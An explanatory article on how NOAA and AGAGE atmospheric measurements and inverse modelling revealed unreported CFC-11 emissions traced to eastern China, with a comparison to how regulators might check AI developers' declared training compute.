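# Checking reported ozone-depleting emissions against the atmosphere, and whether AI compute declarations can be checked in a similar way

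## What the Montreal Protocol counts, what AI rules count, and why reports need a check

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that limits, and in many cases ends, the manufacture of industrial chemicals that destroy ozone. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. It lies in the stratosphere, which begins roughly ten kilometres up. The treaty has 198 parties, including the European Union, and each party reports every year how much of each chemical it made, traded and destroyed. Scientists can test these reports, up to a point, because much of what factories make eventually escapes into the air, where instruments can measure it. Measurements have twice revealed large emissions that the reports could not account for: carbon tetrachloride emissions for decades, and CFC-11 emissions after 2012.

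Some AI developers now have a comparable duty. Several laws apply to a model once its *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes a fixed threshold, and the developer does the counting. It is much less clear for compute than for a gas whether an outsider could detect an undercount. The ozone cases, in which an outside measurement exposed an incomplete account, offer a standard for judging the AI proposals.

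### The two chemicals

CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, has three chlorine atoms and one fluorine atom bonded to a carbon atom. Manufacturers used it mainly to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. Carbon tetrachloride (CCl4) has four chlorine atoms bonded to a carbon atom. It served as a solvent and raw material, and Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) describe it as a major ingredient in making CFC-11 and the related CFC-12.

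Both chemicals are stable enough near the ground for winds to carry them up into the stratosphere. Strong ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms, and the damage follows in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen and forming chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms join and release the chlorine, which can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can repeat this cycle thousands of times before another reaction ties it up. Bromine does similar damage. Emissions fell steeply from the late 1980s, and atmospheric chlorine and bromine began to decline around the turn of the century, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a review that about 230 scientists prepared for the treaty's parties.

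The bans took effect later in developing countries than in developed ones. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* schedule, developed countries had to stop producing and consuming CFC-11 by 1 January 1996. Developing countries had to freeze their levels in July 1999, halve them by 2005, cut them by 85 per cent by 2007 and reach zero by 1 January 2010. The *Annex B* schedule has the same two end dates for carbon tetrachloride. Small exemptions remain for essential uses. Otherwise, making new CFC-11 for foam after 2010 breached the treaty's limits in any country.

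### What parties report each year

Article 7 of the Protocol requires each party to report to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty, how much of each controlled substance it produced and, separately, how much it used as feedstock, destroyed, imported and exported. *Feedstock* is a chemical that a factory uses up in making another chemical. Parties have nine months from the end of the year to send the data. On the current forms, which the parties approved in *Decision XXXVI/12*, they enter gross figures in metric tons, and the Secretariat makes the deductions. A party with nothing to report in a required box should enter a zero rather than leave it blank.

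Of the 198 parties to the Montreal Protocol, 170 met the September 2025 deadline for reporting their 2024 figures, and all but Armenia had reported by late August 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026).

The treaty limits two quantities, production and consumption, which Article 1 defines. With the later rules on feedstock included, the Secretariat calculates them as follows:

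Production = total amount produced − amount destroyed − amount produced for feedstock use at home − exports for feedstock use

Consumption = production + (imports − imports for feedstock use) − (exports − exports for feedstock use)

A few special cases, such as methyl bromide for fumigating cargo, add further terms. "Consumption" in this sense measures supply, so nobody has to observe a foam factory using the gas, and a ton that sits in a warehouse counts the same as a ton that goes into foam.

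The Protocol's limits apply to groups of chemicals, so Article 3 requires the amount of each chemical to be multiplied by its ozone-depletion potential before the amounts are added up. This potential is how strongly a chemical depletes ozone relative to CFC-11. *The Montreal Protocol* (2019) lists it as 1.0 for CFC-11 and 10 for halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing agent.

The deductions matter a great deal for carbon tetrachloride, as the world totals for 2024 show:

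| Carbon tetrachloride, 2024 | Metric tons |
| --- | --- |
| Total produced | 352,946 |
| Produced for feedstock use at home | 319,093 |
| Exported for feedstock use | 23,843 |
| Destroyed by producers | 10,841 |
| Production after the deductions | −831 |

The last row applies the formula to the totals, although the Secretariat calculates each party's figure separately. Fourteen parties made almost 353,000 tons of a chemical that the world phased out in 2010, but their combined production as counted against the limits was slightly negative. A negative result is legitimate and can arise when a country destroys recycled material, or destroys or exports material from stockpiles.

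Reimann and colleagues trace the feedstock exemption to two assumptions: that only about 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape, and that feedstock production would decline. The second proved wrong, since the 2022 assessment lists rapidly expanding feedstock use among its concerns for the ozone layer. The amount that leaks matters a great deal in the case of carbon tetrachloride. The exemption also makes the reports harder to verify. Whether a given ton was feedstock depends on how it was used after it was made, and the Secretariat learns that from the government concerned.

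The Secretariat can compare the reports with one another. Exporters named the destination for 99 per cent of what they shipped in 2024, by weight. Importers, for whom naming the source is voluntary, named it for 72 per cent. The Secretariat compiles these entries and shares them with the countries at the other end of the trade. Parties reported more exports (642,927 tons) than imports (607,251 tons) in 2024, but more imports (418,609 tons) than exports (343,689 tons) in 2013. Some of the mismatch may be innocent, since a shipment can leave in December and arrive in January. Comparing the two sides of a trade can expose a clerical error or an omission by one partner, but it cannot reveal a chemical that a country makes, uses at home and leaves off its forms.

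Compliance reviews have the same weakness, because they rely on figures from the government under review. Mozambique first reported that its 2024 consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the replacements that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, was equivalent to about 1,184,000 tons of carbon dioxide, against a limit of about 655,000. It later corrected the figure to about 652,000, and the Secretariat recorded it as compliant. Four other parties were also found compliant after correcting their data. There is no sign of bad faith, and governments have good reason to correct a wrong figure.

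### From production to emissions

Almost none of these numbers measures emissions. The treaty counts what countries make and trade, but the ozone layer is damaged by the chemicals that escape, sometimes decades after they were made. Foam from the 1980s still gives off CFC-11 today. Specialists call the amount of a chemical left in old foam, refrigerators and other products its *bank*. A country can truthfully report zero production for years while its bank keeps leaking. Banks can also cross borders unreported, because Article 1 excludes chemicals inside manufactured goods such as foam panels. Factories add to emissions too, by losing some gas when they make, move or use feedstock.

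The main exception is HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Parties report emissions of it directly for each factory, including leaks from equipment and vents. Yet the 2022 assessment found global HFC-23 emissions as much as eight times larger than expected, so even directly reported emissions need a check.

Analysts make a *bottom-up estimate* of emissions by combining reported production, known uses and assumed leak rates. A *top-down estimate* starts from concentrations measured in the air. An invented example in round numbers shows how analysts compare the two.

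Suppose the bank of some gas holds 1,000 gigagrams (1 Gg is 1,000 metric tons) and analysts believe 3 per cent of it leaks each year, which is 30 Gg. Factories also report making 200 Gg a year as feedstock, and a loss rate of 0.5 per cent adds 1 Gg. They report no production for other uses. The bottom-up estimate is therefore 31 Gg a year.

Now suppose that measurements put the total amount of the gas in the atmosphere at 5,000 Gg. Its *atmospheric lifetime*, the amount in the atmosphere divided by the amount removed each year, is 50 years, so natural processes remove 100 Gg a year. Without any emissions the total would fall by 100 Gg. Measurements show it falling by only 60, so emissions must have replaced the other 40:

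Emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air ÷ lifetime) = −60 + (5,000 ÷ 50) = 40 Gg

The reports leave 9 Gg unexplained. Secret production could explain the gap, but so could a bank that leaks at 3.9 per cent a year instead of 3, or a lifetime of 55 years instead of 50, which would lower the top-down figure to 31 Gg and close the gap. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, and its strength as evidence depends on how well scientists know the lifetime and the bank. A sudden change in the mismatch is stronger evidence than its size, because an error in the assumed lifetime would not normally cause a jump from one year to the next.

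The parties have made this comparison routine. At a meeting in Rome in November 2019, they instructed their Scientific Assessment Panel to compare bottom-up and top-down estimates and address any discrepancies. The panel had already highlighted the carbon tetrachloride discrepancy in 2010 and 2014, and SPARC, an international research project on the stratosphere, held a workshop on it in 2015. The panel's next full report, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

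### Declared compute

For AI, the quantity at issue is the number of arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP. A model's *declared compute* is the total FLOP its developer reports using for training. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures hardware speed. A legal threshold can use either unit, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states might enforce an international AI agreement.

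Developers have two standard ways of working out the total. One starts from the model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

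The other calculation starts from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run actually achieves. A run on 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 40 per cent utilisation for 65 days again uses about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A regulator who receives both calculations can compare them, much as the Ozone Secretariat compares exports with imports. The results will sometimes differ even when the developer reports honestly. The factor of six applies to ordinary training on a fixed body of text. It leaves out abandoned runs, and it fits reinforcement learning badly, because the model uses compute to write many trial answers before training adjusts its parameters. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, the formula should include only that fraction. The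 hardware calculation covers everything the chips did, useful or not. Most of the inputs to both calculations come from the developer's own records.

Several laws impose duties based on this number. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the technical documentation it keeps for regulators must include the training compute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and set to take effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶, as does the decree implementing South Korea's AI Basic Act. At the US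 federal level, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Under Article 7, a country files a return even if it made no CFC-11. By contrast, a developer that estimates its model's training compute to be below the European threshold does not have to notify the Commission, and California's law uses training compute to decide which developers have duties but does not require anyone to publish the figure. A developer that undercounts its compute may therefore file nothing, leaving no false declaration to check.

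Proposed treaties would require more. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, five of which include reporting of compute use. In the kind of regime they analyse, most existing hardware would be monitored because its owners declared it when the agreement began.

A declaration can understate compute in several ways. The simplest is to leave out a run. A developer can also report one run as several, which is called *run-splitting*. It might train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, save it, and continue from the saved copy under a new name for another 6 × 10²⁵. Each part stays below a threshold of 10²⁶, although the finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶. Rules that count cumulative compute, as the European and Californian ones do, cover this case, but a regulator still has to discover that the second run continued the first. A developer can also list every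 run but understate the hardware time or the utilisation. In the earlier example, declaring 25 per cent utilisation instead of 40 would cut the total from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to 2.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP without changing the declared chips or dates.

Three of the eight proposals would have inspectors rerun declared workloads to check the developer's account. This could expose doctored figures for a disclosed run, but it would not reveal a run the developer never disclosed. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals give more attention to policing known facilities than to finding hidden ones. They also expect that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden capacity will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

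Air samples revealed CFC-11 that no government had reported. A similar check on AI compute declarations would need evidence of undeclared training runs that doesn't come from the declarer.

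## How global measurements showed that CFC-11 emissions had risen

Two networks measure CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs one, and research groups from several countries run the other, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE). In 2018 scientists from NOAA and partner institutions used NOAA's readings to show that global emissions had risen after 2012, while countries were reporting almost no production. The concentration of CFC-11 was still falling, but by about one part per trillion (ppt) a year less than before. One ppt is one molecule of the gas in a trillion molecules of air, so the result depended on very precise measurements and on knowing how quickly the atmosphere destroys CFC-11.

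### How the networks measure CFC-11

CFC-11 survives for about half a century, long enough for winds to mix it throughout the lower atmosphere, so the stations do not need to be near factories. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021) put the difference in concentration between the poles at only about 1 per cent in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, a review for the treaty's parties. A dozen sites on remote coasts, mountains and ice sheets are therefore enough to track the global average.

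*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018), the study that reported the rise, used measurements from 12 such sites, from the Canadian Arctic to the South Pole. About once a week, when the wind was blowing from a clean direction, staff filled a pair of flasks with air and sent them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. There a gas chromatograph passed each sample through a long tube that slows some gases more than others, so that CFC-11 came out at a characteristic time. One instrument then measured how strongly the gas captured electrons, and a mass spectrometer sorted charged fragments of its molecules by mass. Six of the sites also had automatic analysers that took readings several times a day, which gave NOAA three sets of measurements to compare. After the mass spectrometer was upgraded in 2009, the two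 flasks in a pair typically agreed to within 0.25 ppt, or 0.1 per cent.

AGAGE and its predecessors have measured CFC-11 since 1978, mostly with instruments at their stations. *History of chemically and radiatively important atmospheric gases* (Prinn, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) describes a network of ten main stations. At five of them, an instrument takes 36 measurements of CFC-11 a day, with a typical precision of 0.2 per cent. Such frequent sampling catches brief plumes of pollution that weekly flask samples miss. Analysts filter those plumes out when they calculate the global average and study them separately to locate emissions.

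Scientists can convert a detector's signal into a concentration only by comparing it with a standard, a tank of air that contains a known amount of CFC-11. NOAA and AGAGE each prepare their own standards by weighing out the pure gas. Some researchers have argued for a single central standard, but AGAGE prefers to keep more than one because an error in a shared standard could go unnoticed. At four sites where both networks sampled between 1993 and 2017, NOAA's readings averaged 0.9993 times AGAGE's, and the ratio stayed consistent to within about 1 per cent.

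Slow drift in a calibration standard is a bigger problem than a constant offset because it looks like a change in emissions. If a standard always reads 1 per cent high, every emissions estimate is 1 per cent too high, but the estimates still show the trend. From 2008 to 2012, readings from NOAA's electron-capture instruments fell about 0.2 ppt a year faster than AGAGE's, a difference equivalent to almost 5 Gg a year of emissions. The discrepancy became negligible when NOAA revised its scale in 2016.

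### From concentrations to emissions

Scientists calculate yearly CFC-11 emissions as in the invented example earlier, by adding the yearly change in the amount in the air to the yearly loss. The loss is the amount in the air divided by the atmospheric lifetime, and almost all of it takes place 15 to 30 kilometres up.

The instruments measure ppt, whereas emissions are a mass. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that releasing 100 Gg of CFC-11 would raise its global concentration by 4.3 ppt, so 1 ppt corresponds to about 23 Gg. (A simple count of molecules gives 24 or 25 Gg. The lower figure suits surface readings, because air near the ground contains more CFC-11 than the stratosphere does.)

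The table below applies the formula to round figures for the decade before 2012 and for the years around 2016. All rows except the first two are in Gg or Gg a year.

| | 2002–2012 | Around 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concentration (ppt) | 247 | 231 |
| Yearly change (ppt) | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| Amount in the air | 5,681 | 5,313 |
| Yearly change in that amount | −48.3 | −23.0 |
| Yearly loss, 57.5-year lifetime | 98.8 | 92.4 |
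| **Emissions, 57.5-year lifetime** | **50.5** | **69.4** |
| Yearly loss, 52-year lifetime | 109.3 | 102.2 |
| **Emissions, 52-year lifetime** | **61.0** | **79.2** |

With the longer lifetime, calculated emissions rise from about 50 Gg a year to about 69. The decline in concentration would have slowed somewhat anyway, because there was less CFC-11 left to destroy. If emissions had stayed at 50 Gg a year, the concentration would have been falling by about 1.8 ppt a year around 2016, compared with 2.1 earlier, but it was actually falling by 1.0. The emissions estimate is sensitive to small errors, because a mistake of 0.1 ppt a year in the rate of decline changes it by 2.3 Gg a year.

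Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions of 54 ± 3 Gg a year for 2002–2012 and 67 ± 3 Gg a year for 2014–2016, a rise of 13 ± 5 Gg a year. This is less than the 19 Gg rise in the table, partly because the dates differ. The decline of 1.0 ppt a year is for mid-2015 to mid-2017, while the published emissions cover 2014 to 2016. Chipperfield and colleagues report a decline of about 1.1 ppt a year for 2014–2018, for which the formula gives emissions of 67 Gg a year.

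For the published estimate, Montzka and colleagues also used a more detailed calculation that divided the atmosphere into three boxes, one for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere. In this model, 95 per cent of emissions entered the northern box, air moved between boxes at fixed rates, and CFC-11 was destroyed only in the stratosphere. A separate model with 12 boxes gave very similar results. To test how much the choice of stations mattered, they recalculated the global average from many randomly chosen sets of stations. The average varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 ppt, which corresponds to emissions of 1.5 to 3 Gg a year.

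The lifetime is much less certain than the measurements. The best estimate at the time was 52 years, with a range of 43 to 67. Montzka and colleagues used 57.5 because it was close to the lifetimes in the three-dimensional models they later used as a check. In the table, using 52 years instead adds about 10 Gg to the emissions estimate for each period but leaves the rise almost unchanged, at 18 Gg. In the published calculation, the whole range of lifetimes contributes only ±1.5 Gg to the uncertainty in the rise.

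### What changed after 2012

Scientists had expected the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 to speed up, because production was ending and old foam would have less CFC-11 left to leak each year. They projected that the rate of decline would increase by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002. Instead, it stayed at 2.1 ppt a year for a decade, which was already puzzling, and then roughly halved. All three of NOAA's measurement systems recorded the slowdown.

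The change is easier to appreciate next to what countries reported. These are the three-box emissions estimates from Montzka and colleagues, with production for all uses, including feedstock:

| Year | Estimated emissions (Gg) | Reported production (Gg) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 103.9 | 99.8 |
| 2002 | 54.4 | 31.8 |
| 2007 | 51.6 | 2.8 |
| 2012 | 50.9 | 0.3 |
| 2013 | 58.7 | 0.0 |
| 2014 | 68.9 | 0.1 |

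Old foam was still leaking CFC-11, so only the rise in emissions was surprising. Faster leakage from old products could have explained it, but Montzka and colleagues thought unreported production was more likely.

The 13 Gg figure may also understate the problem, because it compares emissions with their earlier average, and emissions should have fallen since then. NOAA's 2018 fact sheet on the study gives the expected decline in CFC-11 concentration for 2015–2017 as 2.5 ppt a year. By the formula above, that corresponds to emissions of about 35 Gg, which is about 32 Gg below the published estimate for 2014–2016. This larger gap is less certain than the 13 Gg figure because it depends on a forecast of how quickly old foam would leak.

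The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres was a second sign of rising emissions. Industry releases most CFC-11 in the north, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so northern concentrations stay slightly higher while emissions continue. The difference had been shrinking for years, but after 2012 it grew by about 50 per cent. Chipperfield and colleagues later put it at 1.8 ppt in 2012 and 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017. CFC-11 concentrations had last fallen this slowly, and the difference had last been this large, in the late 1990s, when countries were still reporting more than 50 Gg of production a year.

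Slower mixing between the hemispheres would also widen the difference. Montzka and colleagues calculated that the mixing time would have had to lengthen from 1.1 to 1.7 years to account for the whole change. Other industrial gases should then have built up in the north too. The refrigerants HCFC-22 and HFC-134a showed no such effect, so any change in mixing was less than 10 per cent.

The difference between hemispheres is not a reliable measure of the size of the rise, though. Between 1978 and 2016, each additional 10 Gg of yearly emissions was associated with an increase of about 0.36 ppt in the difference. By that relationship, a 13 Gg rise would have added about 0.5 ppt, roughly half the increase that the networks recorded. Air moving between the stratosphere and the lower atmosphere may be part of the reason. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues note in *Quantifying the Imprints of Stratospheric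 Contributions to Interhemispheric Differences* that this movement can substantially affect the difference at the surface.

The most direct evidence came from Mauna Loa, an observatory about 3,400 metres up in Hawaii. In autumn, some of the air that reaches it has crossed the Pacific from Eurasia, carrying industrial gases. Two of these, HCFC-22 and the solvent dichloromethane, rose and fell together in the samples every autumn from 2009. CFC-11 showed no strong link with either gas until after 2012, when samples rich in HCFC-22 began to be rich in CFC-11 as well. Calculations of the air's path connected these samples with eastern Asia.

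The Mauna Loa result does not depend on the lifetime of CFC-11 or on a global average. Air sinking from the stratosphere could confound it, because that air contains less of all these gases and can make them vary together. But this influence is relatively weak in autumn, and it would not explain why CFC-11 began to vary with the other gases only after 2012.

AGAGE's data supported the finding, and Prinn and colleagues also found emissions rising after 2010. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that emissions were higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, by 11 ± 3 Gg a year using one network's data and 17 ± 3 Gg a year using the other's. Two further records don't depend on the networks' flasks or standards, because they measure how much infrared sunlight CFC-11 absorbs. In the satellite record, the decline in CFC-11 slowed from about 1.2 per cent a year to about 0.5 per cent after 2012. At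 Jungfraujoch, a mountain station in Switzerland, it slowed from 1.1 per cent a year to 0.7 per cent. Natural sources don't explain the rise in emissions, because air trapped in polar snow from before industry made CFC-11 contains no detectable amount of it.

### Could changing winds explain the slowdown?

The main rival explanation was a change in the circulation of the stratosphere. CFC-11 is destroyed in the stratosphere, so air that has spent years there has lost much of it and lowers concentrations at the ground when it sinks. If less of this depleted air came down, especially in the north, surface concentrations would fall more slowly even if emissions stayed constant. The box models could not show such a change because they used the same exchange of air every year.

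Changes in winds could realistically have made CFC-11 emissions appear to rise. The stratospheric circulation had shifted for about six years after 2000, and a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that alters winds around the world, arrived in late 2015. Winds high above the equator also switch between easterly and westerly over a cycle of a little more than two years, called the quasi-biennial oscillation. NOAA's *Predicting Interannual Variability of Long-Lived Trace Gas Levels at the Surface*, a research presentation, estimates that ignoring changes in stratospheric transport can bias emissions estimates by about 5 Gg a year, and says this matters most when scientists are trying to detect a change early. Chipperfield and colleagues cite errors of up to 10 Gg in some years. Most of the error cancels out over three to five years as the winds reverse. A single year at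 13 Gg above normal would therefore have been weak evidence that emissions had risen. Three consecutive high years were much stronger evidence, although the errors can take up to five years to cancel out.

Montzka and colleagues tested the explanation with two three-dimensional models that simulate the movement and chemistry of the atmosphere. They ran the models using reconstructions of the actual weather since 2000 and a chosen history of emissions, then compared the simulated concentrations with the measured ones.

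They began with the emissions from the three-box model, including the rise. The simulated decline matched the measurements until 2012, but was too slow after that. This suggested that the three-box model had overestimated the rise, and that winds had caused part of the slowdown in the measured decline. To check, they repeated the simulation with the same emissions but used the winds of 2012 for every later year. The mismatch became much smaller, as it should if unusual winds had caused it.

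Next they restored the actual winds and held emissions at their 2012 level. The simulated concentration then fell faster than the measured one, so changes in the winds could explain only part of the measured slowdown. The measurements lay between the simulation with the full rise in emissions and the one with no rise. Montzka and colleagues concluded that the box model might have overstated the increase by as much as 50 per cent, which would still leave an increase of about 6.5 Gg a year.

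Other results also suggested that emissions had risen. No simulation with constant emissions reproduced the growing difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres. CFC-12 and CFC-113 also break down in the stratosphere, so a large change in circulation should have affected them too, but their declines did not slow as much or for as long. In the simulations, the unusual winds had much less influence in 2017, yet measured CFC-11 concentrations were still falling slowly in the first half of that year.

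In *Evidence of illegal emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals*, a commentary published with the study, Hegglin (2018) agreed that winds alone could not explain the measurements. Hegglin put the uncertainty in the size of the new emissions at up to 50 per cent, mainly because it is hard to work out how air moves between the stratosphere and the layer below.

Later work made a large role for the winds less likely. Researchers combined the data from both networks, estimated the wind-related error in each year using two three-dimensional models and two reconstructions of the weather, and removed that error. Annual emissions still rose by 13 ± 7 Gg, from 56 Gg in 2008–2012 to 69 Gg in 2014–2017. Chipperfield and colleagues treat this result as replacing the earlier suggestion that circulation might account for about half of the increase.

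The ±7 is one standard deviation, so the corrected rise is slightly less than two standard deviations from zero, which on its own would be only moderately strong evidence. The Mauna Loa samples make it much harder to attribute the rise to chance or to the winds, because they showed CFC-11 arriving in polluted air. But Hawaii is thousands of kilometres from Asia, so scientists needed stations much closer to the source to work out where the gas was coming from and in what quantity.

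## How the CFC-11 emissions were traced to eastern China

The evidence came from two stations downwind of China, one at Gosan on South Korea's Jeju Island and the other on Hateruma, a Japanese island about 200 kilometres east of Taiwan. Both take frequent readings, and plumes from Asian industry reach them before the wind has fully diluted the gas, so the plumes appear as short spikes in CFC-11. From 2013, these spikes got bigger. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used the spikes to estimate emissions. They found that emissions from eastern mainland China had roughly doubled, with most of the increase around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

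Their method, *inverse modelling*, calculates which emissions best explain the measured concentrations, given the recorded winds. Unlike the global calculation, it can locate a source, but its accuracy depends on how well a computer model reproduces the winds.

### Separating spikes from the background

The Gosan station stands on a 72-metre cliff about 500 kilometres north-east of Shanghai. An automatic instrument there samples the air every 130 minutes and measures a standard before and after each sample to correct for drift. *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia* (Arnold, Manning and colleagues, 2018) describes the station and one of the methods that Rigby's team later applied to CFC-11. The paper is about other industrial gases, but the steps are much the same.

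When the wind blows from the open ocean, the instrument measures the *background*, the slowly changing concentration in well-mixed air. When the wind comes from an industrial region, the reading rises above the background. Analysts can use only this excess, called the *enhancement*, to estimate emissions from nearby sources, so they have to get the background right. If they set it 1 ppt too low, every enhancement looks 1 ppt too large and the emissions estimate is too high.

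The background at Gosan also varies with the wind. In summer more of the air comes from the south, where concentrations of industrial gases are lower. Arnold and colleagues therefore began with clean-air readings from Mace Head, on the west coast of Ireland. The calculation then adjusted them separately for air entering the region from 11 directions and heights.

### Running the winds backwards

Researchers next work out where each air sample had been. They use a dispersion model, a program that moves thousands of virtual particles along with the recorded weather. They release the particles at the station and run the model backwards in time. For each hour of measurements, Arnold and colleagues followed 5,000 particles back over 30 days.

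The researchers counted only the time that particles spent within 40 metres of the ground, where air picks up emissions. A particle that crossed an industrial city at a height of three kilometres contributed nothing for that part of its journey. The result is a map called a *footprint*, which shows how much a fixed rate of emissions from each square would raise the concentration at the station. The values are high just upwind of the station and low farther away, because a plume spreads out as it travels.

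Practically no CFC-11 breaks down on a journey of a few days, so doubling the emissions from a square doubles its contribution to the reading, and the whole problem becomes linear:

Measured concentration = (footprint × emissions) + background + error

For sample *i* and a map with many squares, this becomes:

yᵢ = Hᵢ₁x₁ + Hᵢ₂x₂ + … + bᵢ + εᵢ

Here y is the measured concentration, each H is the footprint value for one square, each x is the unknown emissions from that square, b is the background and ε is the error, which includes mistakes in the modelled winds as well as in the measurement.

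An invented case with only two source regions, north and south, shows how the method separates them. The station takes two samples on days with different winds:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of 1 Gg a year from the north (ppt) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Effect of 1 Gg a year from the south (ppt) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Measured concentration (ppt) | 249 | 239 |
| Background (ppt) | 232 | 232 |
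| Enhancement (ppt) | 17 | 7 |

If N and S are the emissions from the two regions, the samples give two equations:

2N + 0.5S = 17

0.5N + 1.5S = 7

The only solution is N = 8 and S = 2, so the north emits 8 Gg a year and the south 2 Gg. Calculating the two emissions separately requires both samples, and it works because the wind changed between them.

### Solving for the emissions

Real data never fit so neatly. There are thousands of samples, all with errors, and many squares that the wind rarely crosses on its way to the station. Analysts therefore add a *prior*, a first estimate of the emissions with a stated uncertainty, and look for the emissions map that makes the following total as small as possible:

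Total = sum of (measured − modelled)² ÷ (expected error)² + sum of (emissions − prior)² ÷ (prior uncertainty)²

The first sum runs over the samples and grows when the map fits the measurements badly. The second runs over the regions and grows as the map moves away from the prior. This is the Bayesian step, which balances new evidence against what analysts believed beforehand and gives less weight to whatever is more uncertain. A weak prior has a large uncertainty, so moving away from it adds little to the second sum and the measurements determine the result. The full version also allows for errors that tend to occur together.

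If the analysts in the invented case start by assuming that each region emits 5 Gg, give or take 5, and expect errors of 1 ppt in the samples, the calculation gives 7.9 Gg for the north and 2.1 Gg for the south, so their wrong starting assumption has almost no effect on the result.

The prior has much more influence when the winds don't help separate the two regions. Suppose every sample had crossed both regions in the same proportion, so that each Gg from the north always added 1 ppt and each Gg from the south always added 0.5 ppt. True emissions of 8 Gg from the north and 2 Gg from the south would produce an enhancement of 9 ppt, but so would 4 and 10 Gg. With the same prior, the calculation would give about 6.2 and 5.6 Gg, however many samples the station took. This estimate would fit the data very well, but the split would be wrong and the total would be nearly 12 Gg instead of 10. The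 total would be too high because the calculation would attribute too much to the south, whose gas reaches the station more diluted, so more of it is needed to produce the same enhancement.

Arnold and colleagues probably ran into a similar problem when they used Gosan's data alone to estimate China's emissions of carbon tetrafluoride, a greenhouse gas from aluminium smelting and chip making. In five of the eight years they studied, their estimate was between 4.0 and 4.7 Gg. For 2012 it was 8.25 Gg, or 74 per cent of the world's emissions, which global measurements ruled out. They judged that the calculation had most likely put emissions in the wrong places, and noted that a second station on another side of the source region would help a great deal.

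They also tested how weak a prior has to be. When they set its uncertainty at ten times the assumed emissions, it still lowered the estimates. The estimates hardly changed between 100 and 10,000 times, which meant that they depended mostly on the measurements.

To keep the problem manageable, Arnold and colleagues also assumed that emissions stayed constant within each year and were never negative. They merged small squares into about 100 blocks, with smaller blocks where the station was most sensitive, and then split the most informative ones until there were about 150. They also gave less weight to hours when the layer of air that mixes near the ground was shallow, because models simulate pollution poorly then.

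### The rise in eastern China

Rigby and colleagues used both stations. They traced the air with two transport models, NAME from the UK Met Office and FLEXPART, and estimated emissions with four inversion methods, two for each model. On average, the four methods gave these emissions for eastern mainland China:

| Period | CFC-11 emissions (Gg a year) |
| --- | --- |
| 2008–2012 | 6.4 ± 1.2 |
| 2014–2017 | 13.4 ± 1.7 |
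| Increase | 7.0 ± 3.0 |

The uncertainties are one standard deviation, so the increase is a little over two standard deviations from zero.

Rigby and colleagues treated the errors in the four estimates as correlated, so they did not halve the uncertainty by averaging, as they could have if the errors were independent. All four methods used the same measurements, and each transport model was used in two of them. If NAME carried a plume too far north, both NAME results would be wrong in the same direction, and a calibration error at Gosan would affect all four. The uncertainty in the increase is also conservative. It is about equal to the sum of the uncertainties for the two periods (2.9), whereas combining them as independent errors would give 2.1.

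The team also repeated the calculation with different priors and with the data from each station alone, and the rise persisted. A rise caused by the assumed starting map should have changed with a new map, and one caused by a faulty instrument or a small source near one station should not have appeared in the other station's results. A shift in the winds is also an unlikely cause, because the footprints account for each day's wind and the stations' overall sensitivity to eastern China changed little over the period.

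Coal burning emits some CFC-11 in the same provinces, but *Estimation of CFC-11 emissions from coal combustion in China* (Niu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) estimates these emissions at only about 0.23 Gg a year for the whole country.

Eastern China's 7 Gg accounts for 41 per cent of the global rise if the rise is 17 Gg, as estimated from NOAA's data, or 64 per cent if it is 11 Gg, as estimated from AGAGE's. Rigby and colleagues describe the share as "at least 40 to 60 per cent".

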